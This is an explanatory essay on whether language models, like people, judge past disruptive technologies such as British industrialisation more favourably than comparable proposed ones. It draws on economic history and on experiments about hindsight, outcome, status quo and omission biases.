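# Do language models judge past and future disruptive technologies by different standards?

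## The difference between a good outcome and a good decision

Hindsight asymmetry means approving of a past disruptive technology while rejecting a proposed one with similar costs, benefits and risks. Disruptive technologies destroy livelihoods and reorganize society, whatever benefits they eventually bring. Few people today would undo the Industrial Revolution, yet many would refuse a new technology that threatened a comparable upheaval. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may show the same pattern when they answer questions about past and proposed technologies. Few researchers have tested this directly, so much of the evidence comes from experiments with people and from model experiments on related questions.

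The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and their name is now an insult. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* attributes their bad reputation to the "ultimate results" of industrialisation, while granting that its early decades were grim to live through. The Luddites faced those early decades and could only guess at what would follow, so their reputation depends on knowledge they didn't have.

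### What industrialisation cost, and what it brought

Between the 1760s and the 1830s, British manufacturers moved a growing share of production, especially of cotton, from homes and workshops into factories. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). The economy as a whole changed more slowly. Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development* (2022) puts growth in output per head at 0.48 per cent a year from 1700 to 1870, which is modest by modern standards but enough to more than double it over the period. Broadberry also credits the Industrial Revolution with starting a continuous rise in living standards that soon began to spread abroad.

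Life expectancy also rose eventually. A boy born in England and Wales in 1841 could expect to live to 40 and a girl to 42 (The King's Fund, 2018). In England in 2022 to 2024, the figures were 79.4 for boys and 83.3 for girls (Office for National Statistics). Medicine and sanitation contributed greatly to this increase, so it was not all due to industrialisation.

The harms came early, and the best known is that wages stagnated while output grew. Economic historians call this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that output per worker rose by 46 per cent from 1780 to 1840, while the real wage (pay adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years the real wage grew faster, rising by 123 per cent while output per worker rose by 90 per cent.

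Historians have argued over the early figure for decades. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, compares estimates of real wage growth from 1780 to 1840. The 12 per cent comes from Charles Feinstein's wage index, and using Allen's own price index raises it to 18. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35 per cent, and Gregory Clark estimates 46.5. Crafts also lowers the estimated growth of output per worker to about 38 per cent, so on Clark's estimate wages did not lag behind output per worker.

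Historians' estimates differ partly because they count different things. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) uses the pay of workers on yearly contracts, because calculating annual income from day rates requires guessing how many days people worked. The resulting annual incomes keep rising through the Industrial Revolution. But the method also implies a working year of well over 300 days, against fewer than 150 in the medieval period, so some of the higher income came from working more days. Feinstein adjusted earnings for unemployment, dependants and the costs of town life. In his summary, which Equitable Growth reproduces, the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s.

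Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the higher wage series and keeps Allen's, in which real earnings rose by less than 5 per cent between 1790 and 1830, then by about 35 per cent over the next thirty years. It is therefore reasonable to read the pessimists' evidence as showing forty years of little growth in real earnings, though this is not settled.

Machines may not have caused the lean years. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries, population growth as fast as Britain's between 1770 and 1820 would have lowered real wages by about 25 per cent, so a small rise was a good result by comparison. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, also attribute the stagnation to rapid population growth. If they are right, wages might have fallen without factories, and the stagnation is a poor measure of what the technology cost the average worker.

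Averages also hide the people who lost most. Handloom weavers, who wove cloth at home, first gained from mechanisation because spinning machines gave them cheap yarn and plenty of work. Their weekly pay peaked at 276 old pence in 1805 but fell to 75 by 1830, the same as in 1770. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850, on the figures Crafts collects. According to an 1835 parliamentary report cited by Acemoglu and Johnson, a weaver's weekly pay bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by 1818–1825. The power loom was probably not the only cause of their decline. Factories employed only about 11,000 weavers by 1820, and newcomers had for years been crowding into the hand trade, which was easy to enter.

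Children under 13 still made up about a fifth of the textile workforce in 1835, according to earlier research cited in *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025). The paper matches the records of two cotton-mill businesses against the 1851 census and finds that the census missed a third of the factory work done by children aged 8 to 12. Historians disagree about how much of this child labour was new. Most working children were on farms, in service or in small workshops, and even the corrected figures put only about 1.5 per cent of children aged 8 to 12 in cotton. But *Childhood and child labour in the British industrial revolution* (Humphries, 2012), which draws on the autobiographies of working men, finds an upsurge in child labour in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, in old trades as well as in the new factories.

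Suppose a consortium asks a government today for permission to introduce a new system of automated production, and attaches an honest forecast. Average pay will rise by about 5 per cent in forty years. Pay in a skilled trade of some 240,000 people will fall by nearly three-quarters within a generation, and most of the trade will later disappear. More young children will go out to work. After that, if things go well, incomes will rise for as long as anyone can foresee, and people's great-great-grandchildren will live twice as long as they did. The forecasters cannot say how likely that good outcome is, only that it is far from certain.

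This proposal is hypothetical, and its harms are based on the more pessimistic reading of the British record. Someone could easily reject it outright without wishing that the Industrial Revolution had never happened. The question is whether that person would be making a mistake.

### Two questions that sound like one

"Was the Industrial Revolution a good thing?" can mean "did it turn out well?" or "was it right to allow it, given what people knew?" Answering the first question requires an ex post judgment, which uses knowledge of how things turned out. Answering the second requires an ex ante judgment, which uses only what people could know when they made the decision. In conversation, people confuse the two because a good result seems to vindicate the decision. A proposal has no result yet, so it can only be judged ex ante.

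| | Past technology | Proposed technology |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Did it turn out well? | Will it turn out well? |
| The decision | Was it right to allow it, given what people knew? | Is it right to allow it, given what people know? |

The usual comparison is between the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table. Someone who is glad industrialisation happened but refuses the consortium is not necessarily inconsistent, although a critic would say so.

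Suppose a technology's losses are certain and worth 4 units, while its gains are worth 10 units but arrive only with probability *p*. Once the gains have arrived, the balance is 10 − 4 = +6, and anyone may reasonably be glad of the technology. Before they arrive, its expected value is 10*p* − 4, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.4. If *p* is 0.3, the expected value is −1. Someone who goes by expected value could then consistently say that the technology turned out well, that it was wrong to allow it, and that a new one with the same odds should be refused. An asymmetry appears only when someone judges the same decision differently at the same *p*, for example by saying that at 0.3 it was right in 1820 but is wrong today.

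The trouble with the historical half of this comparison is that nobody knows what *p* was. Britain industrialised once, and the evidence available to a decider changed quickly. In 1819 David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, assured Parliament that machines left the demand for workers undiminished. He had some grounds for it. When machines took over spinning, the booming weaving trade had absorbed the displaced spinners, and many economists expected every later machine to be as painless. Two years afterwards Ricardo added a chapter to his main work in which he withdrew the opinion. Acemoglu and Johnson think that the weavers' distress probably moved him, since he had already heard the theoretical argument in 1817 and rejected it. (Some historians read the new chapter more mildly, as still promising workers a gain in the long run.)

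Most of the change was still to come at that point. Britain had about 14,000 power looms in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. Anyone judging the decision by what was known at the time therefore has to pick a date. In 1800 the evidence from spinning was encouraging. By 1821 a careful observer could see a large trade in decline, with no sign yet of the general rise in wages that would come decades later. Paul Seabright, reviewing an earlier book by Acemoglu and Johnson in the TLS (2023), argues that we can diagnose a technology's effects once it has arrived but can hardly predict them beforehand.

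Judging a decision also requires identifying who made it, which is difficult for British industrialisation. No one voted on it, and before 1832 fewer than one adult man in ten could vote on anything. Parliament did make narrower decisions, such as making machine-breaking a capital crime. The government sent some 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, and the weavers' appeals for help went largely unanswered. Someone could think Britain was right to allow the looms but wrong not to help the weavers. They couldn't give that answer to a question that offers only "worth it" or "not worth it", whereas a question about a new proposal tends to prompt discussion of conditions and compensation.

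People's views of the past case and the new one can also bias each other. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, draws on the weavers and the wage lag to argue that governments should steer AI towards work that employs people. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, an opinion piece from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, treats the same history as contested at best and accuses opponents of AI of exploiting it. In each piece, the view of the past fits the view of the future. Someone whose views match in this way would show no asymmetry, but that wouldn't prove they had judged either case well.

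### Four biases that could produce the asymmetry

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. Someone with this bias might suppose that any sensible person in 1821 could have foreseen today's wages. In the arithmetic above, the bias raises the judge's estimate of *p*.

Outcome bias is rating a decision as better or worse because of its result, even though the decider had the same information either way. Even a judge who knows that the chance of success was 0.3 can call the decision wise if it succeeded and reckless if it failed.

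Status quo bias is preferring an option because it is the current state of affairs. People alive today were born into industrial society, so the past technology is now part of what they would defend, and the proposed one threatens it.

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. If a government approves the consortium's plan, everyone can blame it for the ruined trade. If it refuses, later generations may be poorer and die younger, but few people will blame it for refusing.

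Hindsight bias and outcome bias make a successful past technology look better. Omission bias makes a proposed one look worse, and status quo bias can do both. Psychologists have studied all four biases in people, and there are separate experimental literatures on outcome knowledge and on attachment to existing arrangements.

### How a language model comes to give a verdict

A language model's verdict on a technology is the text it produces when someone asks for one. Two stages of training shape that text the most.

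In the first, developers train the model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an immense body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers when the prediction is wrong. Most of what has been written about the power loom comes from people who knew that wages eventually rose, although petitions from weavers and speeches from the 1810s survive. Their textbooks present industrialisation as the start of modern prosperity, and they use "Luddite" as an insult. Writing about a technology that does not exist yet consists of forecasts, sales talk, warnings and quarrels. A model that has learned to continue both kinds of text may give a settled, favourable verdict on the loom and a worried one on a proposed technology without doing anything like weighing the two cases. The model could pick up the writers' biases in this way.

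The second stage trains the model on preferred answers. People, or other models following written guidelines, compare replies to the same request and pick the better one, and developers then adjust the model to produce more replies like it. This could add a bias that the original writing did not contain. If raters prefer hedged answers that mention possible harms when the topic is a current controversy, but care less about hedging on events two centuries old, the model would become more cautious only about proposals. Training could also reduce such a bias if raters reward answers that separate the quality of a decision from its result.

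The reasons given so far for expecting an asymmetry are inferences from how training works. They don't show how large the asymmetry is or whether a given model has one. Finding out requires asking models about past and proposed technologies and comparing the replies, as a few polls have begun to do.

If the asymmetry appears, it could have three explanations. The judge may be biased, using a known result or a preference for the status quo in place of evidence about the decision. The difference may instead be justified caution, because a proposal still carries risks that the past technology is known to have survived, and waiting can keep a choice open until more is known. Or it may be a wording effect, where the questions about past and future ask different things or describe the case differently, and the gap closes once they match.

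## The argument that it is outcome bias

Suppose someone refuses the consortium's proposal but approves of British industrialisation, though the harms are much the same. They know how industrialisation turned out, but they can't know how the proposal would. Nobody deciding about power looms in 1821 knew the outcome either, so it can't have made their decision any better. If the person would stop approving of industrialisation without knowing its outcome, they are rewarding a lucky result. They are also refusing the proposal because its outcome is unknown, which is true of every decision when people make it.

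The argument relies on the psychological claim that people let results affect judgments that should not depend on them. Hindsight bias and outcome bias would both have this effect, and psychologists have tested for both in people.

### Knowing the result makes it seem more likely

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the 1814 war between British forces in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them to estimate the probability of four outcomes. For that war, the outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a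 sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one, so three of those groups were given a false ending.

Among English-speaking students, those given no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2 per cent. False endings also raised estimates. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won put the probability of that outcome at 38.4 per cent, compared with 21.3 per cent among those given no ending. Fischhoff repeated the exercise with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, participants who had read an outcome rated it more probable than those given no ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Measured in odds, the increase was largest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand.

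Students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage said that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who believed that the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Fischhoff compares this with the economic historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians make the existing order look inevitable by emphasising the forces that won. A history of industrialisation that dwells on steam engines and passes over the weavers' petitions would have the same effect.

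Trying to ignore the ending helped very little. In a second experiment, 80 students read an ending and tried to answer as they would have without it. They still gave the reported outcome 9.2 points more than students who hadn't known it. In a third, 94 students guessed how uninformed students had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly below the original 10.8. The third task is the closest to judging the people of 1821, because it requires working out how things looked to someone else who didn't know the ending.

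A shift of this size could reverse a verdict. In the earlier arithmetic, a technology with certain losses of 4 units and possible gains of 10 had an expected value of −1 when its chance of success was 0.3. If hindsight adds Fischhoff's average of 10.8 percentage points, the chance appears to be 0.408 and the expected value appears to be +0.08. The technology's figures are invented, however, and Fischhoff deliberately chose obscure events. Nobody has shown that the shift would be the same for something as familiar as the Industrial Revolution.

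Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of *d* = 0.60. The statistic *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, they also found the bias in judgments about what would happen next, with a *d* of 0.40 among 608 people.

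*Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated the same second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgments made with and without the ending. The pooled effect across all its comparisons was only 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* also lists a failed replication from 2024, but the summary of that study nearly matches Seda's, so the two may report the same data. Psychologists had written more than 800 papers on hindsight bias by 2012, on subjects as different as labour disputes and medical diagnosis. The evidence that the bias exists therefore doesn't depend on this one experiment, but the size of the bias in short historical passages is much less certain.

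Hindsight bias would explain why people approve of past disruptive technologies and think the Luddites should have known better, but it wouldn't explain hostility to new ones. The abstract of *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) treats the bias as a form of overconfidence, in which people underestimate how much they had to learn and so are more likely to be surprised later. Someone who thinks the 1820s were easy to predict may be just as sure about the 2030s, but that confidence could support a hopeful forecast as easily as a grim one.

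### Rating a decision by its result

If people misjudged only the odds, stating the odds should solve the problem. Baron and Hershey (1988) stated them in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In their best-known case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop work because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in the other.

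Twenty undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions, most of them in pairs like this one, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable). Baron and Hershey reminded them to judge the quality of the thinking. The physician's decision scored 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. When the patient made the choice himself, the scores were closer, at 1.00 and 0.75. The students gave equal ratings to nearly half of the pairs, often because they remembered their earlier answer. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

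The other four experiments dealt with possible excuses for the students, such as a suspicion that the physician knew more than the description revealed.

| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Scale | Good result compared with bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions | −3 to 3 | 0.70 higher |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions | −30 to 30 | 3.50 to 4.97 higher, depending on the type of case |
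| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money | −30 to 30 | 9.91 higher |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, and the physician's competence | −30 to 30, and 0 to 100 | 2.90 and 3.41 higher |
| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student choose for them | Yes or no, at prices from gaining $5 to paying $5 | Willingness rose for 18 and fell for 1 after wins; it rose for 5 and fell for 20 after losses |

The ratings of the gambles in the third experiment are the hardest to justify. A man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80 per cent chance of $300, with a fair roulette wheel determining whether the gamble pays. Students rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, their ratings still depended on what the gamble would have paid, averaging 15.1 if it would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

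That last finding also bears on technologies. People can picture what Britain would have missed by refusing the factories, because they live with the results. When a government rejects a technology, nobody finds out what the technology would have done. People therefore credit the decision to allow industrialisation with avoiding a loss, but they rarely blame a government that refuses a technology today for missing out on its benefits.

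Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the surgery case with 692 people online and registered their analysis plan in advance. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could match an answer to an earlier one. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death (*d* = 1.10), and the effect for the patient's own decision was smaller (*d* = 0.77). They put the original effects at 0.53 and 0.21, though the change of design makes the two sets of figures hard to compare. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* lists no other replication, and this one covers a single scenario.

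The replication also complicates the idea that outcome bias is a mistake people would reject on reflection. Aiyer and colleagues asked all participants whether the outcome should count in evaluating the decision, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The average answer was above 4 in every group. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and they showed the bias too, with a *d* of 0.64. Perhaps most people sincerely think results matter. But they answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been defending the rating they had just given.

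A more serious gap for the question of technology is that the surgery experiments compare success with failure, while hindsight asymmetry compares a success with a proposal that has no result yet. If deaths lower ratings and successes barely raise them, outcome bias would do little to explain why people approve of industrialisation. Neither the original experiments nor the replication included a version without a result, so they can't show how much a success raises ratings.

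Baron and Hershey's fifth experiment comes closest. Students said how willing they were to let a classmate choose between gambles for them, learned which gamble the classmate had chosen and whether it had won, and then answered again. Willingness rose for 18 of the 56 students who read about wins and fell for 20 of the 55 who read about losses. Wins seem to have raised trust about as much as losses lowered it, although learning the classmate's choices may also have affected the students' answers.

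If outcome bias explains the approval of industrialisation, a judge who calls the looms a wise decision at a 0.3 chance of success should condemn past technologies that turned out badly, such as asbestos insulation, even if their odds looked just as good beforehand. Outcome bias would not explain why someone approved of every past technology, including the failures.

### Judging the same act in the past and in the future

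People might judge an act more gently simply because it is over, whatever its outcome. Eugene Caruso tested this in 2010 in seven studies, which *Moral self-judgment is stronger for future than past actions* (Sjåstad and Baumeister, 2019) summarises. In six of them, people judged a future transgression more harshly than an identical past one, and the offenders included individuals, corporations and machines. In the seventh, people rated a future donation as more generous than the same donation in the past.

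Sjåstad and Baumeister asked whether people would apply the same standard to themselves. They ran four studies with 915 participants in total. In the first, 194 Norwegian students thought about either the next or the last five years of their lives. They rated, from 0 to 10, how much they should suffer for choices that harmed others and benefit from choices that helped. The average rating for punishment was 6.85 for future harm and 5.34 for past harm. The average rating for reward was 6.37 for future helpful choices and 5.16 for past ones.

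The students' past selves were teenagers, so later studies used older Americans and a span of one year. The pattern held for small dishonesties (*d* = 0.46) and for good deeds (*d* = 0.31), and a fourth study replicated both results with effects of almost the same size. Over all four studies, the effect was 0.50 for bad deeds and 0.40 for good ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The result for good deeds is less certain because it only just reached significance in each of the later studies, and in the fourth it was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for people's mood. The replication was also by the same team. Sjåstad and Baumeister extended Caruso's findings to a new kind of judgment but did not rerun the original studies.

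People seem to judge future acts more strongly than past ones because they still have feelings and a reputation at stake. Participants expected to feel more guilt over future misdeeds than they reported over past ones, and expected more damage to their reputations. Those two expectations statistically accounted for most of the difference in blame. If the same is true of technology, people will blame the consortium more for ruining a trade than they blame the mill owners of the 1820s, but they will also give it more credit for the prosperity it promises. They would judge new technology more harshly overall only if the extra blame outweighed the extra credit, and these studies provide little evidence that it would.

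The past condition also mixes pastness with knowledge of the result, because a person who recalls cutting a corner last year usually knows that nothing terrible came of it. Fischhoff's paper mentions five further experiments that separate the two, at least for judgments of probability. When people didn't know the result, their estimates of how likely each outcome was didn't depend on whether the event was set in the past or the future. Temporal framing may therefore change how strongly people react to an act without changing how likely they think its outcomes are.

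### When a result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that a result can sometimes help in judging a decision. If the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a good result is some evidence that the decision-maker had good reasons, just as drawing a red card from an unfamiliar deck is some evidence about how many red cards it holds. They therefore define outcome bias narrowly, as letting the result affect the judgment when the judge already has all the relevant information that the decision-maker had.

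This objection is strong in the industrial case because nobody knows what the chance of success was. Suppose a judge thinks it was either 0.6 or 0.2 and finds the two equally likely. The judge's estimate is then 0.4, and the expected value on the earlier figures is zero. Success is three times as likely at 0.6 as at 0.2, so on learning that industrialisation succeeded, the judge should give the higher figure a weight of 0.75. This raises the estimate to 0.5 and the expected value to +1. Some approval of industrialisation could come from this kind of reasoning, which involves no bias.

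If the British success shows that disruptive technologies tend to have good odds, it should also raise the estimate for the consortium's proposal and narrow the gap between the two verdicts. A judge who uses that success to defend the gap needs to argue separately that it revealed something specific to the British case, which may be true.

The figure of 0.5 also estimates the actual odds, using evidence that no one had in 1821. An ex ante judgment needs the odds as they looked at the time. The later success is relevant to those odds only if it suggests that the people deciding knew something now missing from the record, such as what mill owners had heard from their customers abroad. A historian can check some of this directly, because speeches, petitions and price lists survive.

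Someone who wants to illustrate past disruption will probably think of the power loom before asbestos, and an example chosen because it succeeded is weak evidence about disruptive technologies in general.

The objection has almost no force when the information is held fixed. A fair roulette wheel has known odds, and the result of one spin adds no information about them, yet the students rated the winning gambler as the better thinker. Baron and Hershey concede that participants may not have believed what they read about the decider's information, but add that the judgment would still be biased unless participants had a good reason for their disbelief. The card experiment addressed a different excuse, that students had little except the result to go on. Baron and Hershey gave them evidence of the classmate's reasoning, and made that reasoning better when the classmate lost. The classmate sensibly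 switched to an ordinary deck after losing with one of unknown composition, but switched away from the unknown deck for no good reason after winning with it. Students still became more willing to trust the winner.

### Whether blame follows the result or the carelessness it suggests

Results may also affect blame because people tend to assume, when something goes wrong, that someone was careless. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, tested this with a story from a 1989 study. A man named Garmess comes home early, hears noises upstairs, sees a shadow in his daughter's bedroom and kills the person there. Depending on the version, the victim is a burglar or the daughter's boyfriend, who had a key. Garmess knew the same things in both versions, but people in the 1989 study rated his blame at 3.61 out of 10 when he killed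 the burglar and 5.78 when he killed the boyfriend.

Nobes and colleagues asked 300 people to rate how negligent, blameworthy and wrong Garmess was, and how much punishment he deserved. Killing the boyfriend raised the punishment rating by 2.00 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and differences in perceived negligence accounted for 1.66 of those points. Perceived negligence explained almost all of the effect on wrongness and more than all of the effect on blame. On these figures, people punished Garmess more because they thought he had been more careless.

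The second experiment, with 241 people, used a sharper contrast in which either the boyfriend died or the burglar escaped unharmed. Perceived negligence was again the main influence on judgments of blame and wrongness. But a little over half of the effect of outcome severity on punishment remained after Nobes and colleagues controlled for negligence, intention and causal responsibility. Most people wanted serious punishment only when Garmess had been careless and someone innocent had died. In a version where he was unarmed and only called out, the outcome did not significantly affect any of the judgments.

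These findings explain how a result affects blame, but they don't show that it should. Garmess was equally careless in both versions, so the result changed how negligent people rated him. Nobes and colleagues discuss whether this is hindsight bias or a more reasonable updating of beliefs. Some psychologists think people blame first and then find negligence to justify it. Ratings collected from the same person in one sitting can't fully settle which comes first.

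If the negligence account is right, people who know that incomes rose with industrialisation will think Parliament acted with more care than people who believe industrialisation ended in ruin. This difference should shrink if the description states how much care Parliament took. If people told this still judged the decision more favourably when they believed the result was better, inferred carelessness couldn't be the reason.

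### Letting results count anyway

The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel gave a reason to let results count even when there is nothing left to infer from them. In the 1970s, both wrote about moral luck, in which people's moral standing depends on things outside their control. Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who deserts his family to pursue his art. He argued that whether the choice was justified depends on whether the man turns out to be a great painter, which he can't know when he leaves. Nagel thought that if the American Revolution had ended in bloody defeat and worse repression, its leaders would have had to blame themselves for what they had brought on their compatriots, however noble the attempt. He saw an unsolved conflict between such judgments and the belief that people are responsible only for what they control.

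Stating the odds doesn't weaken this position, because it doesn't depend on missing information. A person could know that the looms had a 0.3 chance of success, agree that allowing them was a poor bet, and still hold that what followed justified it. Baron and Hershey asked about the quality of the thinking behind a decision, so this view isn't outcome bias as they define it. It would become outcome bias if the person cited today's wages as proof that the people of 1821 must have weighed the odds well.

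Moral luck gives less support for refusing the new technology. The consortium's proposal has no result yet, so on Williams's view whether it is justified is still undecided, which is not a reason to refuse it. The government has to decide on other grounds, presumably the odds and who would bear the losses. To compare the two cases fairly, it would then have to judge the looms on the same grounds. Williams also thought that success does not necessarily remove everyone's grounds for complaint. The painter's family could still reproach him after he became famous, and by the same reasoning the handloom weavers would still have a complaint however rich their descendants became.

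## The argument that it is status quo bias

Status quo bias could explain both verdicts, because people grew up with factories and the consortium's proposal threatens the world they know. Hindsight bias and outcome bias, by contrast, mainly explain why people approve of the past technology.

Suppose the two technologies had arrived in the opposite order. Britain adopted the consortium's system in 1820, and power looms are today's proposal. People have grown up with the system, know about the trade it ruined only from history books, and would be appalled by a plan to abolish it. When they hear that looms would destroy the livelihoods of some 240,000 weavers, they reject them. Each technology has the same harms and benefits as before, so if people's verdicts switch when only the dates change, they aren't responding to anything about the technologies themselves.

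Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size, could produce this switch. Suppose the technology with certain losses of 4 units and possible gains of 10 has a 0.7 chance of success. Its expected value is 7 − 4 = +3, which favors accepting it. Someone who counts losses double, to pick an illustrative weight, gets 7 − 8 = −1 and refuses. Once the technology has succeeded, its gains are what people stand to lose. Undoing it would give back 4 units at most and take away 10, which the same person counts as 4 − 20 = −16. Loss aversion matters for explaining why people refuse a new technology whose expected value is positive. It isn't needed to explain why they keep the factories, because undoing them would be a net loss of at least 6 even if gains and losses counted equally.

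### Choosing the option already in place

Samuelson and Zeckhauser ran the first controlled experiments on status quo bias in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). In one question, participants imagined inheriting money and chose among a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some read a neutral version, while others read that much of the money was already in one of the four and that the taxes and fees for moving it were insignificant. Participants chose an investment much more often when the money was already in it.

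*Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) reports that people chose 17 of the original 24 options most often when the option was the status quo, less often in the neutral version, and least often when something else was the status quo. After registering their plans, Xiao and colleagues repeated four of the questions in two rounds, with 311 and 316 Americans. The table gives their results as Cohen's *h*, which measures the difference between two proportions and has the same benchmarks as *d*.

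| Decision | Chosen as status quo, compared with as an alternative | Chosen as status quo, compared with neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a road-safety budget | 0.44 or more | 0.19 or more |
| Investing an inheritance | 0.16 to 0.47 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| Choosing a college job | 0.27 to 0.75 | 0.23 to 0.58 |
| Choosing a car colour | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

The bias reappeared in three of the four questions, although many of the individual differences for investments and jobs were small enough to be chance. The exception was the question about car colours, which may help to explain why people stick with what they have. A dealer has one colour available, but the buyer can get another just by asking, and most people know which colours they like. In the other questions, participants may have imagined difficulties that the text left out, such as moving house for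 a new job. Xiao and colleagues suggest this explanation but couldn't test it. If it is right, some of the apparent bias is a sensible response to the difficulty of change, which is far greater for an industrial upheaval than for a new investment.

People also favour the services they already use. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Both groups chose from the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it, and 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group received. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep it, and 5.8 per cent preferred the reliable one.

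Car insurance shows a similar split. When Pennsylvanians could give up part of their right to sue in return for lower rates, 75 per cent kept the full right, according to Xiao and colleagues. In New Jersey, where drivers had to pay extra for the full right, only 20 per cent chose it. Any other differences between drivers in the two states are probably too small to explain such a gap.

### Doing nothing, and having lasted

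In most of these cases, people keep the status quo by doing nothing, so omission bias could produce the same answers. The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron separated the two biases in 1992, using cases where things would change unless somebody acted. People still leaned towards inaction, which suggests that some apparent attachment to the status quo is reluctance to act. One likely reason is regret, which people often feel more strongly when a bad result follows from something they did. Later experiments, cited by Xiao and colleagues, give some evidence that the two biases also operate independently.

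The distinction between status quo bias and omission bias matters because many technologies spread without anyone's permission. The consortium has asked for permission, so granting it would be both an action and a change, and both biases favour refusal. If the system were already spreading by itself, as the looms did, the government would have to act to keep things as they were. Status quo bias would then favour a ban, and omission bias would favour letting the system spread. An experiment that presents new technologies only as requests for permission can't distinguish the two biases.

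People may also favour existing arrangements because of two simpler assumptions. The psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall argue that people tend to assume, often without thinking, that whatever exists is good (the existence bias) and that whatever has lasted is better (the longevity bias). One Thing Better's *This One Question Predicts How You Feel About New Technology* gives two examples. People who imagine a candidate winning an election rate that result as more likely and more positive, and people rate acupuncture more favourably when they read that it is 2,000 years old than when they read that it is a couple of centuries old.

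Existence bias, which favours what already exists, and longevity bias, which favours what has existed longer, would both favour the power loom over a proposed technology. Only longevity bias would favour factories over smartphones, because both exist but factories are older. A technology's age can also be real evidence in its favour, since people tend to abandon things that fail badly. That evidence is weaker if people would not have noticed the failure or could not have stopped using the technology.

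### Technologies from before and after a person's birth

Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, come closest to measuring hindsight asymmetry in people. They ran four online studies with 2,454 adults. The first used aerogel, an extremely light solid made by replacing the liquid in a gel with gas. Few people have heard of it, so Smiley and Fisher could vary its apparent age. About 400 participants read that aerogel was now widely used. Half read that it was invented 15 years before they were born, and half that it was invented 15 years after, so someone born in 1980 saw either 1965 or 1995. Participants then rated its impact on society from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive).

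Participants who thought aerogel was invented before they were born rated it more favourably, with a *d* of 0.25, or about a quarter of a point on the scale. The later date lowered ratings slightly, but they were still favourable on average, so the result falls short of hindsight asymmetry.

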